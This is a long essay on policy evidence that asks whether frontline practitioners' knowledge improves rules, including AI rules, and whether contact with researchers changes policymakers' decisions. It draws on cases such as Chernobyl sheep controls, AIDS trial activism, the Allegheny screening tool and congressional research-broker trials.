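Secrecy, unequal power and a lack of contact matter here only if frontline practitioners know something that would change a rule, and they may not. A nurse might tell a drafting committee something it could have read in the vendor's manual, or something true only of one hospital. One way to check is to take cases where people close to a problem claimed to know better, find the rule at stake, and ask whether it changed and whether the change helped.

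The two cases that scholars cite most come from outside AI.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986, thunderstorms dropped radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, North Wales and Scotland. In June, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains that the ban was based on how quickly lambs excrete caesium, which halves the concentration in their meat about every 12 days. Cumbrian samples had reached 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a measure of radioactivity), above the limit of 1,000. A lamb at that level would have fallen to about 450 after three weeks on clean grass.

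But the grass stayed contaminated. Officials had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as research had found that lowland clay does. Upland soil is acidic and full of organic matter, and plants growing in it kept taking up the caesium. In July the ministry made the ban indefinite.

The farmers knew how the ban would affect them. They normally brought lambs down to better pasture, fattened them for three weeks and sold them for their only large income of the year. They didn't have enough good grass to keep the lambs any longer. Choosing when to sell also took skill, because it depended on prices, disease, the state of the pasture and the condition of the ewes. Farmers passed this tacit knowledge on by apprenticeship, and none of it was in the ministry's files. They were also used to uncertainty, but official statements had sounded certain. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied the Cumbrian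 farmers and argued in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that people's trust in scientific advice depends on the relationships and identities they feel it affects.

Some of the rules did change. In August 1986, the government began a scheme called Mark and Release because of overgrazing. Inspectors measured live sheep on the farm and painted a mark on any above the limit. Farmers could move or sell the marked sheep but not slaughter them until they passed a later test. By 1991 the government had paid farmers more than £8 million in compensation, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the UK parliament. In 1997, a permanent working group brought farming unions, retailers and consumer groups into planning for radiation emergencies, on the advice of scientists who had seen the farmers' experience.

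I think this case supports a narrower claim than the common story that the farmers were right and the scientists wrong. Nisbet's account gives no sign that the farmers knew caesium would stay in the grass, and a soil scientist who had worked on uplands could have corrected the scientists' mistake. The farmers' knowledge also did not end the restrictions, which The Independent reports still covered 334 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria after 26 years. The restrictions ended in 2012, after officials stopped relying on a fixed limit for each sheep and estimated the dose to people who ate the most lamb. That dose averaged less than 0.09 millisieverts a year, far below the usual reference level of 1.

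In the first week, the farmers could have improved the order to hold the sheep. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, suspect that this would have taken little more than information about how sheep behave and how hill farms make money.

### AIDS patients and the design of drug trials

To get clean data, American researchers testing AIDS drugs in the 1980s enrolled similar patients, turned away people who had taken certain other medicines, and threatened to expel participants who took anything extra. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes what AIDS activists knew about the effects. Patients joined trials to get drugs they couldn't get otherwise. Some lied about their medical history to get in, and others secretly took a second drug once enrolled. Trials that offered an unattractive treatment struggled to recruit anyone. So rules meant to keep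 the data clean made it unreliable, and researchers could easily miss this because participants who cheat don't report it.

Terry Sutton, an activist who feared going blind from an infection, couldn't join a trial because he had already taken another drug for the same condition. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial.

The activists also learnt the science. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, wrote down every word he didn't understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary. Alvan Feinstein of Yale had already described an alternative kind of trial in 1983. He distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups to get a clean answer, from "pragmatic" ones, which allow for the messiness of ordinary medicine so that the answer is useful to ordinary doctors. The activists gave supporters of pragmatic trials evidence about how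 patients behaved.

AIDS activists won voting seats on the National Institutes of Health committees that oversee AIDS drug development. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits them with widening access to experimental drugs and speeding up approval by two or more years. Anthony Fauci, who ran the federal institute responsible for the trials, said in a 2024 interview, *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, that the rigid approach had worked for other diseases but didn't suit HIV, and "the activists knew it".

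The activists knew how people behaved in trials, but they had no special way of knowing which untested drug would help. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* cautions that early access didn't always give patients the best outcomes. The activists also brought more than a thousand demonstrators to the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters in 1988, so the case can't show that good information alone would have been enough. *Community engagement group model in basic and biomedical research* reports that in later research on an HIV cure, scientists have still often almost finished a study protocol before discussing it with community members.

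Collins and colleagues think the activists succeeded because they learnt enough science to propose workable trials, which few outsiders have the time or education to do. They would rather have scientists learn what practitioners know, by spending long enough among them to talk fluently about the work without being able to do it. Their best example, from the Brazilian fishing village of Siribinha, is also the clearest case here of frontline knowledge correcting a rule. Without having to become scientists, the fishers taught researchers when local fish spawn, and the researchers found that the official closed season came at the wrong time. Changing it helped both the fishers and conservation.

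### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

The best-known AI case began in 2016, when Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. When someone phones in a report, the tool uses government records to give the family a risk score from 1 to 20. A call screener sees the score and decides whether to recommend an investigation. In the original version, the highest scores required an investigation unless a supervisor approved an exception.

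*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, used a software fault to study how screeners responded to wrong scores. The tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, so screeners had sometimes seen the wrong score. The researchers worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a wrong score, even when ignoring it required a supervisor's approval. This wasn't a planned experiment. Screeners could also look up family records themselves, so some of their advantage may have come from having correct data rather than better judgement.

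In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of decisions and interviewed child welfare screeners. If the county had relied on the algorithm alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With screeners deciding, the gap was 9 points. The screeners said they looked at the whole situation, including what the caller had alleged, and allowed for the algorithm's weaknesses. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, and the results on accuracy were mixed. The 20-point figure is hypothetical, since the county never let the algorithm decide alone.

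This knowledge is relevant to the county's rule about what a high score should trigger, and to any law that requires a human to oversee an algorithm. It supports letting screeners overrule the score and giving them information the software lacks. The county replaced the original model in late 2018. It kept people in charge of the decision, but it had planned to do so from the start, so the screeners deserve little credit for that. In 2022, Oregon stopped using a tool inspired by Allegheny's. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Allegheny's tool discriminated against families with disabilities, which neither study had set out to test.

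In a later randomized trial at another American child-protection agency, however, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills found that giving workers a risk score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. The screeners' knowledge is therefore a better reason to combine people with software than to remove the software.

### Developers who build on other companies' models

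Most developers of AI products start with a model that someone else trained. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of these developers and surveyed 86. They then compared the developers' concerns with 874 incidents from a public database of AI failures. The team recruited 13 of the interviewees by contacting 667 people through Hugging Face, and the other five through its own network.

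The developers were worried about safety but often had to guess what the rules required. One was told not to use "untrusted" outside software libraries, with no definition of the term, and said that "sometimes we need to decide by ourselves". In the survey, 79% agreed that interpreting safety policies was a challenge. Practice varied as a result, with some developers testing a model with a few random questions and others combining automatic measures with human review. Collecting users' feedback on safety was the least common practice in the survey, and about one in eight respondents never did it.

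Gao and colleagues want policymakers to replace broad principles with a checklist for each stage of development, and perhaps a light form of certification with several levels. That would change documents such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They don't report that anyone has adopted the idea. The finding would still help people who draft standards, because they can't tell from the text alone that two careful developers read it differently.

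### Who can overrule the system?

Laws often require human oversight of AI without specifying what the human should be able to do. In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) looked at how oversight works in practice. They interviewed people who build, run or maintain AI systems, drew a flowchart of each system with them, and documented 20 of the systems in a public repository called Fabric.

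They had expected three kinds of oversight but found four:

| What the human can do | Systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the final output | 4 |
| Decide only when the AI doesn't meet a set condition, such as being confident enough | 4 |
| Approve or reject the output, or change the input and try again | 5 |
| Use the output, or ignore it, as part of a larger piece of work | 7 |

One system assesses people over 65 from a video of them exercising. One model turns the video into an animated skeleton, and a physiotherapist checks it and can ask for a new recording. A second model then writes the risk report, which nobody can change. A company could truthfully say that a physiotherapist oversees the system, even though no one oversees the report that the patient reads. All four systems whose output nobody could change were regulated, so regulation didn't guarantee that someone could change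 the output.

This would improve the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems. Guidance on that requirement could include questions about who can change each output and what they see before deciding. Jorgensen and colleagues instead propose adding the information to the documentation that accompanies a model, and report no change to any rule so far. Knowledge was failing to reach the people they interviewed, as well as failing to get from them to others. Most couldn't name any guidelines on best practice in AI governance, and some wanted to know what other industries did.

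Jorgensen and colleagues recruited many interviewees through their own networks, couldn't check what they were told, and didn't test whether any form of oversight worked. Some interviewees realised only halfway through the conversation that their system contained more than one model, so someone who works with a system every day can still be wrong about how it is built. Drawing the system with an outsider seems to be a good way to find such mistakes.

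### A start-up reads the AI Act

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes developers reading legal requirements for themselves. In November 2025, eight employees of a start-up that makes AI for industrial training spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements that Jarvers had extracted from the EU AI Act. They wrote down what they already did, suggested ways to comply, and placed each requirement on a chart of effort against benefit.

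The participants liked the requirement to log what the system does. Customers often described errors incompletely, and the team already wanted a tool to trace what had happened, so one installation served both purposes. They found that the company already met another requirement, telling users when they are dealing with AI, and only had to document it. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management as high effort and low benefit. One participant thought the requirements "could mean everything and nothing".

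Two complaints are specific enough for the European Commission to act on. The Act provides for a simplified technical documentation form for small companies, but it was still missing eighteen months after the law was passed, so the start-up didn't know whether to write the full version or wait. The team also struggled to find anything to do under the Act's data governance rules, because it uses other companies' models and doesn't train its own. The Commission could fix the first problem by publishing the form and the second by publishing a page of examples.

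The workshop produced a 12-month plan at the company, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos report no change to the Act or its guidance. The company's products weren't in the high-risk category. Jarvers is both the company's AI governance officer and the lead researcher, so colleagues may have been polite about an exercise he designed, although an outside researcher helped run it. The study followed the results for eight weeks. Seven of the eight participants still said afterwards that governance competes with product quality for time and money.

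### What one person can see

One objection to using frontline knowledge is that each practitioner sees few cases. In the late 1990s, many parents watched their children develop signs of autism soon after the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The signs were real, but the vaccine didn't cause them, and the epidemiological evidence already pointed against a link. Collins and colleagues blame journalists and some social scientists for treating the parents' accounts as if they could offset that evidence. Enough parents refused the vaccine that measles outbreaks returned.

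AI may have a similar problem. In Gao and colleagues' study, developers rated irresponsible or unintended use of their software lowest of eight safety concerns, but it played a part in 30.9% of the incidents in the database. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the concern still scored 4.21 out of 5, the interviewees hadn't built the systems involved, and incident databases mostly contain failures that the public can see. I still wouldn't rank risks by asking developers which ones worry them.

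How much the small sample matters depends on what the practitioner is claiming. A farmer who says the ban leaves the flock without grass needs only one farm to show a gap in the order. The triage nurse who says the sepsis alert goes off after an inhaler needs only a few patients. A claim about what causes something, or how common it is, needs data from many places, and a drafter should pass it to a researcher before putting it in a rule. Experts can have the wrong sample too. The ministry's scientists had good evidence about caesium in soil, but it came from lowland clay.

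### Jobs, products and self-interest

Practitioners also have interests of their own. The start-up's developers had the lowest opinion of the requirements that would create paperwork for them and mainly help auditors. If the EU dropped every requirement that developers find tedious, outsiders would lose much of their ability to check what companies do. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept this and say that overseeing self-interested organisations requires evidence.

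A drafter can partly guard against practitioners' self-interest by separating what they report from what they recommend. Developers are the right people to ask how many hours a document takes and whether writing it has ever helped them find a fault. Someone who also answers to the public should decide whether the document is worth those hours. Asking people whose interests conflict also helps. If a vendor's engineer and a nurse who dislikes the product describe the same fault, self-interest probably doesn't explain their agreement.

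People's interests can be hard to guess. Even among the hill farmers subject to the Chernobyl controls, a few in Wales worried that if the controls were lifted, shoppers might misunderstand and stop trusting Welsh lamb.

### When practitioners disagree

A committee that invites one farmer or one patient may get someone whose views are not typical of the group. AIDS activists were often more radical than most gay men, and a gay researcher complained to Epstein that the activists had no more right than he did to speak for the community. One activist said later that she had represented activists, only a subset of people with AIDS. Some of the younger sheep farmers accepted the monitoring as a necessary evil that kept customers confident.

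Some disagreements between practitioners disappear when the drafter asks about their working conditions. One of the systems in Fabric automatically sends students feedback on their quizzes unless a teacher chooses to check it first. Two teachers who disagree about that setting may have different classes, and the drafter could explain when each choice makes sense. Other disagreements are about values, such as how much risk a dying patient should be allowed to take. Interviewing more patients will show how opinion divides, but someone with authority still has to decide. Clinical researchers were also arguing about pragmatic and fastidious trials before the activists arrived, and nobody stopped consulting them because of it.

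### Harms that haven't happened yet

The objection I find hardest to answer is that frontline practitioners have no experience of the worst dangers from AI. No nurse or content moderator has seen an AI system help somebody start a pandemic, and a committee of frontline practitioners would probably spend its time on false alarms and working conditions. Those are real problems, but a government that waited for experience of the worst dangers would act too late. Estimating such risks takes experiments, threat models and specialists in fields like virology.

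Practitioners can still say whether a precaution will work when the danger is new. A rule might require companies to test for dangerous abilities before release, and rely on the developers who build on a model to catch whatever the tests miss. Gao and colleagues' interviews suggest that some of those developers will try only a handful of questions, which weakens the rule against any danger, new or familiar. When fallout from Chernobyl reached British hills, neither farmers nor officials had dealt with anything like it there, and measuring it took scientists, but the farmers could still have said that the response would leave their sheep without food.

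I would give most frontline practitioners' views little weight on how likely a new kind of catastrophe is, but a lot of weight on whether people will carry out the precautions against it. I would give model testers' views on likelihood somewhat more weight because they may see early signs of a new danger.

### What would settle the question

These cases are a biased sample. Scholars write about farmers and patients who turned out to know something useful, and have less reason to study the many times an official ignored a practitioner and was right. None of the cases compares a rule written with frontline knowledge to the same rule written without it.

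A standards body could make that comparison by having three teams write guidance on each of perhaps twenty narrow subjects, such as alerts in emergency departments or quality checks on labelled data. All the teams would get the same brief, research papers and time. One would work from the papers alone, another would include paid frontline practitioners, and the third would include a researcher who had spent two weeks watching the work, to test Collins and colleagues' proposal. The body would assign drafters to teams at random so that the better writers didn't all end up in one group.

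Workplaces that had no part in the drafting would then try the guidance without knowing who wrote it. They could count the instructions staff couldn't follow, the planted faults staff missed, and the hours spent. Regulators would judge whether they could enforce each version. A year later, somebody could check which versions covered the incidents since then.

If the drafts by teams with practitioners were no better, the case for including practitioners would have to rest on fairness, at least for those subjects. If the observer's team did just as well, governments could get most of the knowledge by sending researchers to watch people work, which is easier than finding nurses who have time for a committee. Producing sixty drafts would be expensive. Bodies that already write codes and standards could more cheaply publish each draft and record whose comment led to each change. That would show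 whether practitioners had changed the text, though not what it would have been without them.

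## Does closer contact change what policymakers do?

Briefings, brokers and fellowships connect policymakers with practitioners and researchers, on the assumption that policymakers will act differently afterwards. The best tests of this assumption come from outside AI, mainly from child and family policy, public health, city administration and development economics. Nearly all put policymakers in touch with academics or other specialists, and none involved practitioners such as nurses or data labellers, so the results apply to AI only indirectly.

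### Few organisations check

In 2020, Oliver and colleagues searched for organisations that try to bring research and policy together. They aimed to cover Britain fully and added prominent examples from abroad. They found 513 organisations running 1,923 activities, from newsletters to secondments, with a large increase since 2010. Only about 6% of the activities had a public evaluation.

That 6% is 141 divided by 2,321. Oliver and colleagues sorted the 1,923 activities under nine headings, such as training researchers or building partnerships, and the headings add up to 2,321 because one activity could count under several. Dividing by 1,923 would give 7%, but the 141 may also count some evaluated activities more than once, so neither figure is exact. The 141 come from only 57 evaluations.

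Most of those evaluations were summaries of finished projects, often written by people who had worked on them. Participants usually said they valued the events. Training for policymakers was often too academic to use at work, and research partnerships tended to benefit the researchers more than their partners. Oliver and colleagues found no robust evaluation that convincingly showed an effect on decision-makers' use of evidence.

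An activity can work even if nobody has evaluated it, and a search of websites will miss reports that organisations do not publish. But contact also has drawbacks, because hundreds of programmes compete for the same officials' attention, and an official who wastes an afternoon with one professor may refuse to meet the next.

### A matching service in the US Congress

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration (RPC) is a knowledge broker that works from a manual. Its staff first ask a congressional office what it is working on and what evidence would help, so that researchers answer questions the office already has. The staff then find researchers in that field, train them in how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow, and match a team with the office. RPC staff sit in when the team and the office meet. Afterwards the office can ask for more help, such as a fact sheet, an expert witness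 or comments on a draft bill.

*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pilot in which ten offices made 79 requests. About 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours responding, or three to four hours per request.

In the larger test, run in 2019, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and, separately, 226 researchers to either the RPC or a control group (*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, 2021). Control offices received publicly available research materials on child and family policy, and control researchers got a standard training course. For the offices, the trial therefore tested contact against documents, which is a harder test than contact against nothing.

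About six months later, staff in the RPC offices valued research for understanding an issue (conceptual use) 7% more highly than staff in the control offices did. The groups did not differ in how much they valued it for deciding a policy (instrumental use) or defending a position already taken (tactical use). Public records showed that about 23% more of the RPC offices than of the control offices introduced a child or family bill containing research language, although the RPC offices were no more likely to introduce a child or family bill at all.

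The survey result is fragile. Crowley and colleagues tested three kinds of use, and only one was statistically significant by the usual threshold, with a p-value of 0.04. It would not have been significant after a standard correction for running three tests. Staff who have just spent time with helpful researchers may also feel obliged to say research is valuable.

The result on bills is more interesting because it measures what the offices did. But "23.30% more" could mean either 23% more offices or a gap of 23 percentage points. The published percentages fit 92 offices rather than 96, and 60 of the 92 introduced at least one bill with research language. If the two groups were equal in size, about 33 RPC offices and 27 comparison offices introduced such bills under the first reading, and about 35 and 25 under the second. In a simple comparison, the smaller gap could easily arise by chance,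 but the larger one rarely would. Scott, Crowley and colleagues later wrote that RPC offices were "over 20% more likely" to introduce such bills, which fits the smaller gap better.

Either way, the offices introduced bills, and most bills never become law. The coders also assessed the bills' wording rather than their quality. They counted calls for new research as well as references to studies and statistical results, so a bill that ordered a report on foster care could qualify even if its drafters had read no research. A bill could also qualify if its sponsor had already decided what to do and then added a supporting statistic, which is the tactical use of research that the RPC hopes to discourage.

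The people who designed and oversaw the trial also lead the RPC, and one of them helped analyse the data. That is a good reason to want a second trial by people with no stake in the programme, though it doesn't make the result wrong. The bills are public, so somebody else could also code them again. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* (Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes an adaptation of the RPC to Texas, but its initial evaluation covers only legislators' priorities and the researchers' starting skills, not whether the programme changed anything.

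The academics may have changed more than the offices did. As the trial went on, control researchers had less contact with policymakers and came to see it as less useful for their research. Researchers in the RPC kept up their contact and learnt more about the lobbying rules.

### What an observer saw in the same programme

The RPC hoped that researchers and congressional staff would keep talking without its help. To find out whether they did, Guillot-Wright and Oliver interviewed 17 policymakers, 23 researchers and five RPC staff for *Improving the influence of evidence in policy creation* (2022). Guillot-Wright also moved to the Washington area and watched 24 of the meetings.

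Most of the contacts were brief and tied to a single meeting. The RPC had meant to introduce people to each other, but it became the go-between. Staffers stayed in touch with its employees, who had arranged everything and sent the follow-up material, and the researchers lost track of what happened to their work. One researcher wondered whether it "just sort of disappears into the ether of the Hill".

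The meetings were often muddled. Some staffers found the number of researchers in the room overwhelming, and some researchers arrived to find that nobody wanted to discuss their subject. The RPC had replaced its live training with videos, which most of the researchers didn't watch.

Guillot-Wright and Oliver also report that staffers' attitudes to evidence did not change. This is compatible with the trial, even though the trial found a change, if that change was small. If the control offices averaged 4 on the survey's five-point scale, a 7% difference is less than 0.3 points, which could easily go unnoticed among 17 interviewees. The interviews make a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a smaller one.

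This study is only partly independent, although Scott, Crowley and colleagues call it independent. Guillot-Wright and Oliver did not design or run the RPC, but both also co-wrote the paper on the trial. They still reported that the programme had missed one of its main aims.

That failure may not matter much to a busy office. A staffer with one reliable person to call doesn't need to keep in touch with twenty professors, and the people interviewed about the California legislature also preferred a permanent broker. Anyone copying the RPC for AI should probably spend less on introductions and more on retaining brokers.

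### Emails and briefings for state legislators

Sending research is much cheaper than arranging meetings. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with state legislators on health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. Over about a year, 3,034 legislative offices received up to 75 emails with short research summaries, and 1,016 received none. Each email came from a named researcher the legislator could reply to. Each mailing led to an average of two substantial exchanges, such as a request for a meeting.

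Legislators who got the emails published 24% more social media posts that mentioned COVID-19 and used research language. Scott and colleagues estimate that the emails produced 789 extra posts, or about one for every four legislators over 16 months. Around 70% of all the legislators never published such a post. The researchers counted posts by searching for roughly 200 phrases, so a post that misread a study counted the same as one that described it correctly.

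Legislators who got the emails published fewer posts that called for new research or for sharing it. In the paper's results, they published 31% as many as the control group, or 69% fewer, but the paper's summary gives the fall as 31%. Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators who receive plenty of research may see less need for more. If so, a steady supply of summaries on AI could make legislators overconfident about how much anyone knows.

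A social media post is much less significant than a vote, but it isn't trivial. According to *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking* (Evidence & Policy Blog, 2024), speeches, hearings, press releases and conversation are among the most frequent uses of scientific information in Congress.

Other experiments have measured something closer to a policy decision. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, used field experiments to study how staff briefings, colleagues' cues and group discussion affect the positions legislators take. Zelizer explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that the method is to give randomly chosen legislators information about a real bill and see whether their positions change. Scott and colleagues cite a study in which legislators who received a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill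 were 60% more likely to support it.

This is the strongest sign that contact can change what legislators do. But legislators who support a bill more after a briefing may have understood it better, or may only have heard more about it than about rival bills. A company that pays for a briefing could benefit from the same effect.

Briefings may also influence people who don't attend them. The Niskanen Center describes research finding that when legislators join a new committee mid-term, their usual cosponsors begin to vote with them more often on that committee's subject, presumably because they trust a colleague who is now better informed. A broker with little time might do best to find the member others follow on AI.

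### Why cities drop ideas that worked

If lack of contact were the main obstacle, officials who had helped design a study would usually act on its results. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) tested this by following up 73 randomized trials in 30 US cities. The Behavioural Insights Team, which advises governments on behavioural science, had run the trials with city departments between 2015 and 2019. Each tested a nudge, a small change in wording or presentation meant to influence what people do. One trial sent a simpler letter to drivers with unpaid traffic fines.

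These cities had very close contact with the team. City staff helped design each trial, lawyers and communications teams checked it, and the team presented the results to city leaders. Years later, staff from 15 trials mentioned the results, and in 14 cases they remembered them correctly. Yet the cities adopted the tested nudge after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

| Type of trial | Share of nudges the cities adopted |
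|---|---|
| The nudge had no effect or a negative one | 25% |
| The nudge seemed to help, but chance could explain it | 25% |
| The nudge had a positive, statistically significant effect | 30% |
| The city already sent the letter or message before the trial | 67% |
| The city sent the letter or message for the first time in the trial | 12% |

Strong results made little difference to whether policymakers adopted a communication. Adoption was 55 percentage points higher for existing communications than for new ones. Researchers, nudge specialists and officials who forecast the results had expected a gap of 11 points.

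DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A department that already posts notices about unpaid fines can change the wording once, and the better version goes out every month. But if a department sent a postcard only for the trial, it has to find someone to run the mailing the next year, and it usually doesn't. Cities that didn't adopt a new communication had stopped sending anything, rather than going back to an older version.

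Printing costs don't explain the gap, because it was just as wide for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Differences between well-run and badly run cities don't explain it either, because the gap also appeared between trials in the same city. The choice between existing and new letters wasn't random, so something else about the projects could still be responsible, but adding a long list of controls did not shrink the gap.

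The finding that evidence hardly matters is less certain. Cities adopted 17% of the nudges in the third of trials with the smallest effects and 38% in the third with the largest. With only 73 trials, that difference could be real or due to chance. Six of the adoptions came from trials that had tested several nudges, and in five of those the city chose the most effective one. Good evidence may help officials choose which version of a letter to send, even if it doesn't affect whether they send one.

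When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful nudges, the employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top, and stronger evidence and simple reminders at the bottom. Because of inertia, the cities gained only a third of the improvement they would have had if they had adopted every nudge that worked.

### Brazilian mayors and projects designed with governments

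An experiment in Brazil shows that information alone can sometimes change what policymakers do. Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and those mayors' cities became more likely to send such letters. The mayors had learnt about a cheap policy with a clear benefit, without helping to design the research or building a relationship with the researchers. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that the evidence had a larger effect in cities that already sent taxpayers something. This fits the American pattern, though they accept that another model could explain it.

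Working together from the start seems to do more, but the evidence isn't experimental. Bonargent (2024), in *Can Research with Policymakers Change the World?*, examined more than 500 research projects in development economics, mostly in Africa and Asia. All were funded by the International Growth Centre, which has local offices and must report to its main donor on what its grants achieve. About 3% of the projects without a policymaker as a partner led to an observed policy change, and the rate was 17 to 20 percentage points higher for projects with one.

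One partnership was with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which was struggling with false reporting by factories. Researchers worked with the regulator to develop and test a new system of outside audits. The audits became more accurate and pollution fell, so the regulator changed its rules.

Partnership alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference between projects with and without partners. Governments choose to work on questions they already want to act on, and they choose researchers who are good at dealing with officials. Bonargent controls for researchers' recorded characteristics but not for their skill or effort, so she treats the estimate as an upper bound. She also counts commissioning more research as a policy change, although a government can do that to put off a decision.

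In the Growth Centre's records, projects proposed in the two years before an election were about ten percentage points less likely to have a policymaker as partner, and the partnerships that did form were about 15 points less likely to change policy. Researchers from the top universities were the exception, perhaps because they had the money and staff to keep a project going while politicians were busy. A programme that wants to involve hospitals or small charities should therefore start soon after an election, because such groups can't keep a project going until politicians have time for it.

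### How much carries over to AI

Legislative staff who work on AI policy, like those who work on child and family policy, have too many subjects and too little time, and they need someone who can answer a question within a week. The RPC's practice of asking an office what it needs before looking for an expert would suit AI policy just as well.

But researchers on child abuse could draw on decades of published studies. On AI, the most relevant evidence may be only a few months old or may not exist, or a developer may hold it and refuse to release it, in which case a broker can't pass it on. Competition for legislators' attention is also fierce, and a volunteer who can spare six hours is unlikely to outweigh company lobbyists. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million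 between them.

The lesson about inertia probably carries over best, because it concerns how organisations work rather than what they know. It suggests changing something that already exists rather than creating something new. For example, the hospital of the triage nurse whose sepsis alert goes off after patients use an inhaler may already have a form for reporting faulty equipment. If it added a box for AI alerts, the reports would reach people whose job is to read them. A new national portal for AI complaints might be better designed but would need its own staff, budget and publicity every year.

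Much of AI policy has no existing form to change, so good evidence alone may not be enough. A government starting a new testing scheme or code would be wise to decide at the outset who will update it and when, so that later findings can be incorporated.

The trials also leave out practitioners such as content moderators, whose knowledge policymakers are most likely to miss. A professor can summarize research in two pages and take a morning off to present it, but a content moderator may have no research to summarize, may lose pay for the morning, and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Contact with practitioners might therefore work less well than contact with academics, or it might work better, because practitioners can tell legislators things their offices couldn't find in published sources.

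### AI policy has no comparable evaluation

Nobody seems to have published a trial or other controlled comparison of whether meeting researchers or practitioners changes policymakers' decisions about AI. The closest study is an experiment on getting legislators' attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails contained expert information about AI, some told a story, and some only described the think tank. All invited the office to a webinar.

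In *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) report that expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with a plain description. Chance could explain the difference between the two. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in economic competition, and well-staffed legislatures responded more.

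This is encouraging for frontline practitioners, who usually have stories rather than statistics, though a vivid story can mislead a legislator as easily as inform one. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether people clicked on a link, signed up for the webinar or attended it. They did not measure whether anyone voted differently or changed a bill.

Programmes that work directly on AI policy mostly count their own activity. In its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI says it briefed over 200 parliamentarians and built a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers. The briefings may have changed some politicians' minds, but others may have agreed to a briefing because they were already worried. Without a comparison group of similar politicians who had no briefing, nobody can tell how many were persuaded.

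The evidence on fellowships has the same problem. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review for donors, reports that Horizon had placed every fellow and that everyone who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. That is a good record for a careers programme, but it doesn't show whether the offices that took fellows wrote better laws.

### A trial that would settle it

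American state legislatures would be the best place for a proper test because they produce so many AI bills. Transformer counts 1,346 in 48 states in 2026. The organisers could recruit offices that are about to introduce an AI bill and randomly assign them to three groups. Every office would get a short written summary of the research on its subject. The second group would also meet a researcher twice and could ask follow-up questions. The third would have the same meetings, joined by a frontline practitioner paid for their time, such as a nurse for a bill on hospital software.

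Counting research language in bills, as Crowley and colleagues did, would no longer work. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) reports that congressional offices and outside groups now use AI to draft bills, many of them full of errors. A chatbot can add a paragraph of citations in seconds, so citations are even weaker evidence than before that anyone read the research.

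A better measure would be whether the bill improved. Before the organisers assign offices to groups, an independent panel could read each draft and list its faults, such as a test that nobody knows how to perform or a definition that misses the software the sponsor wants to cover. The panel should include members who disagree about AI regulation, and list only faults that both supporters and opponents of the bill would recognise. When the legislative session ends, reviewers who don't know which office was in which group would count the faults that remained. They would also record which bills passed and whether the corrections stayed in.

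The trial would have to be much larger than the one in Congress. Suppose offices correct 20% of the serious faults when they get only the summary, and meetings raise this to 35%. If each office contributes one bill and the reviewers follow one serious fault in each bill, the trial needs about 140 offices per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the RPC pilot's rate of about 29 hours of researchers' time per office, the 280 offices in the two groups that have meetings would take roughly 8,000 hours, or four to five years of full-time work. A large foundation could afford this, but finding 420 willing offices in one session would be hard.

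Legislators in the same state also share staff and committees, so some of what the nurse says will reach offices in the other groups and make the meetings look less useful than they are. Assigning whole states to groups would prevent this but leave too few states to compare. The organisers could instead ask every office at the end whom it had heard from.

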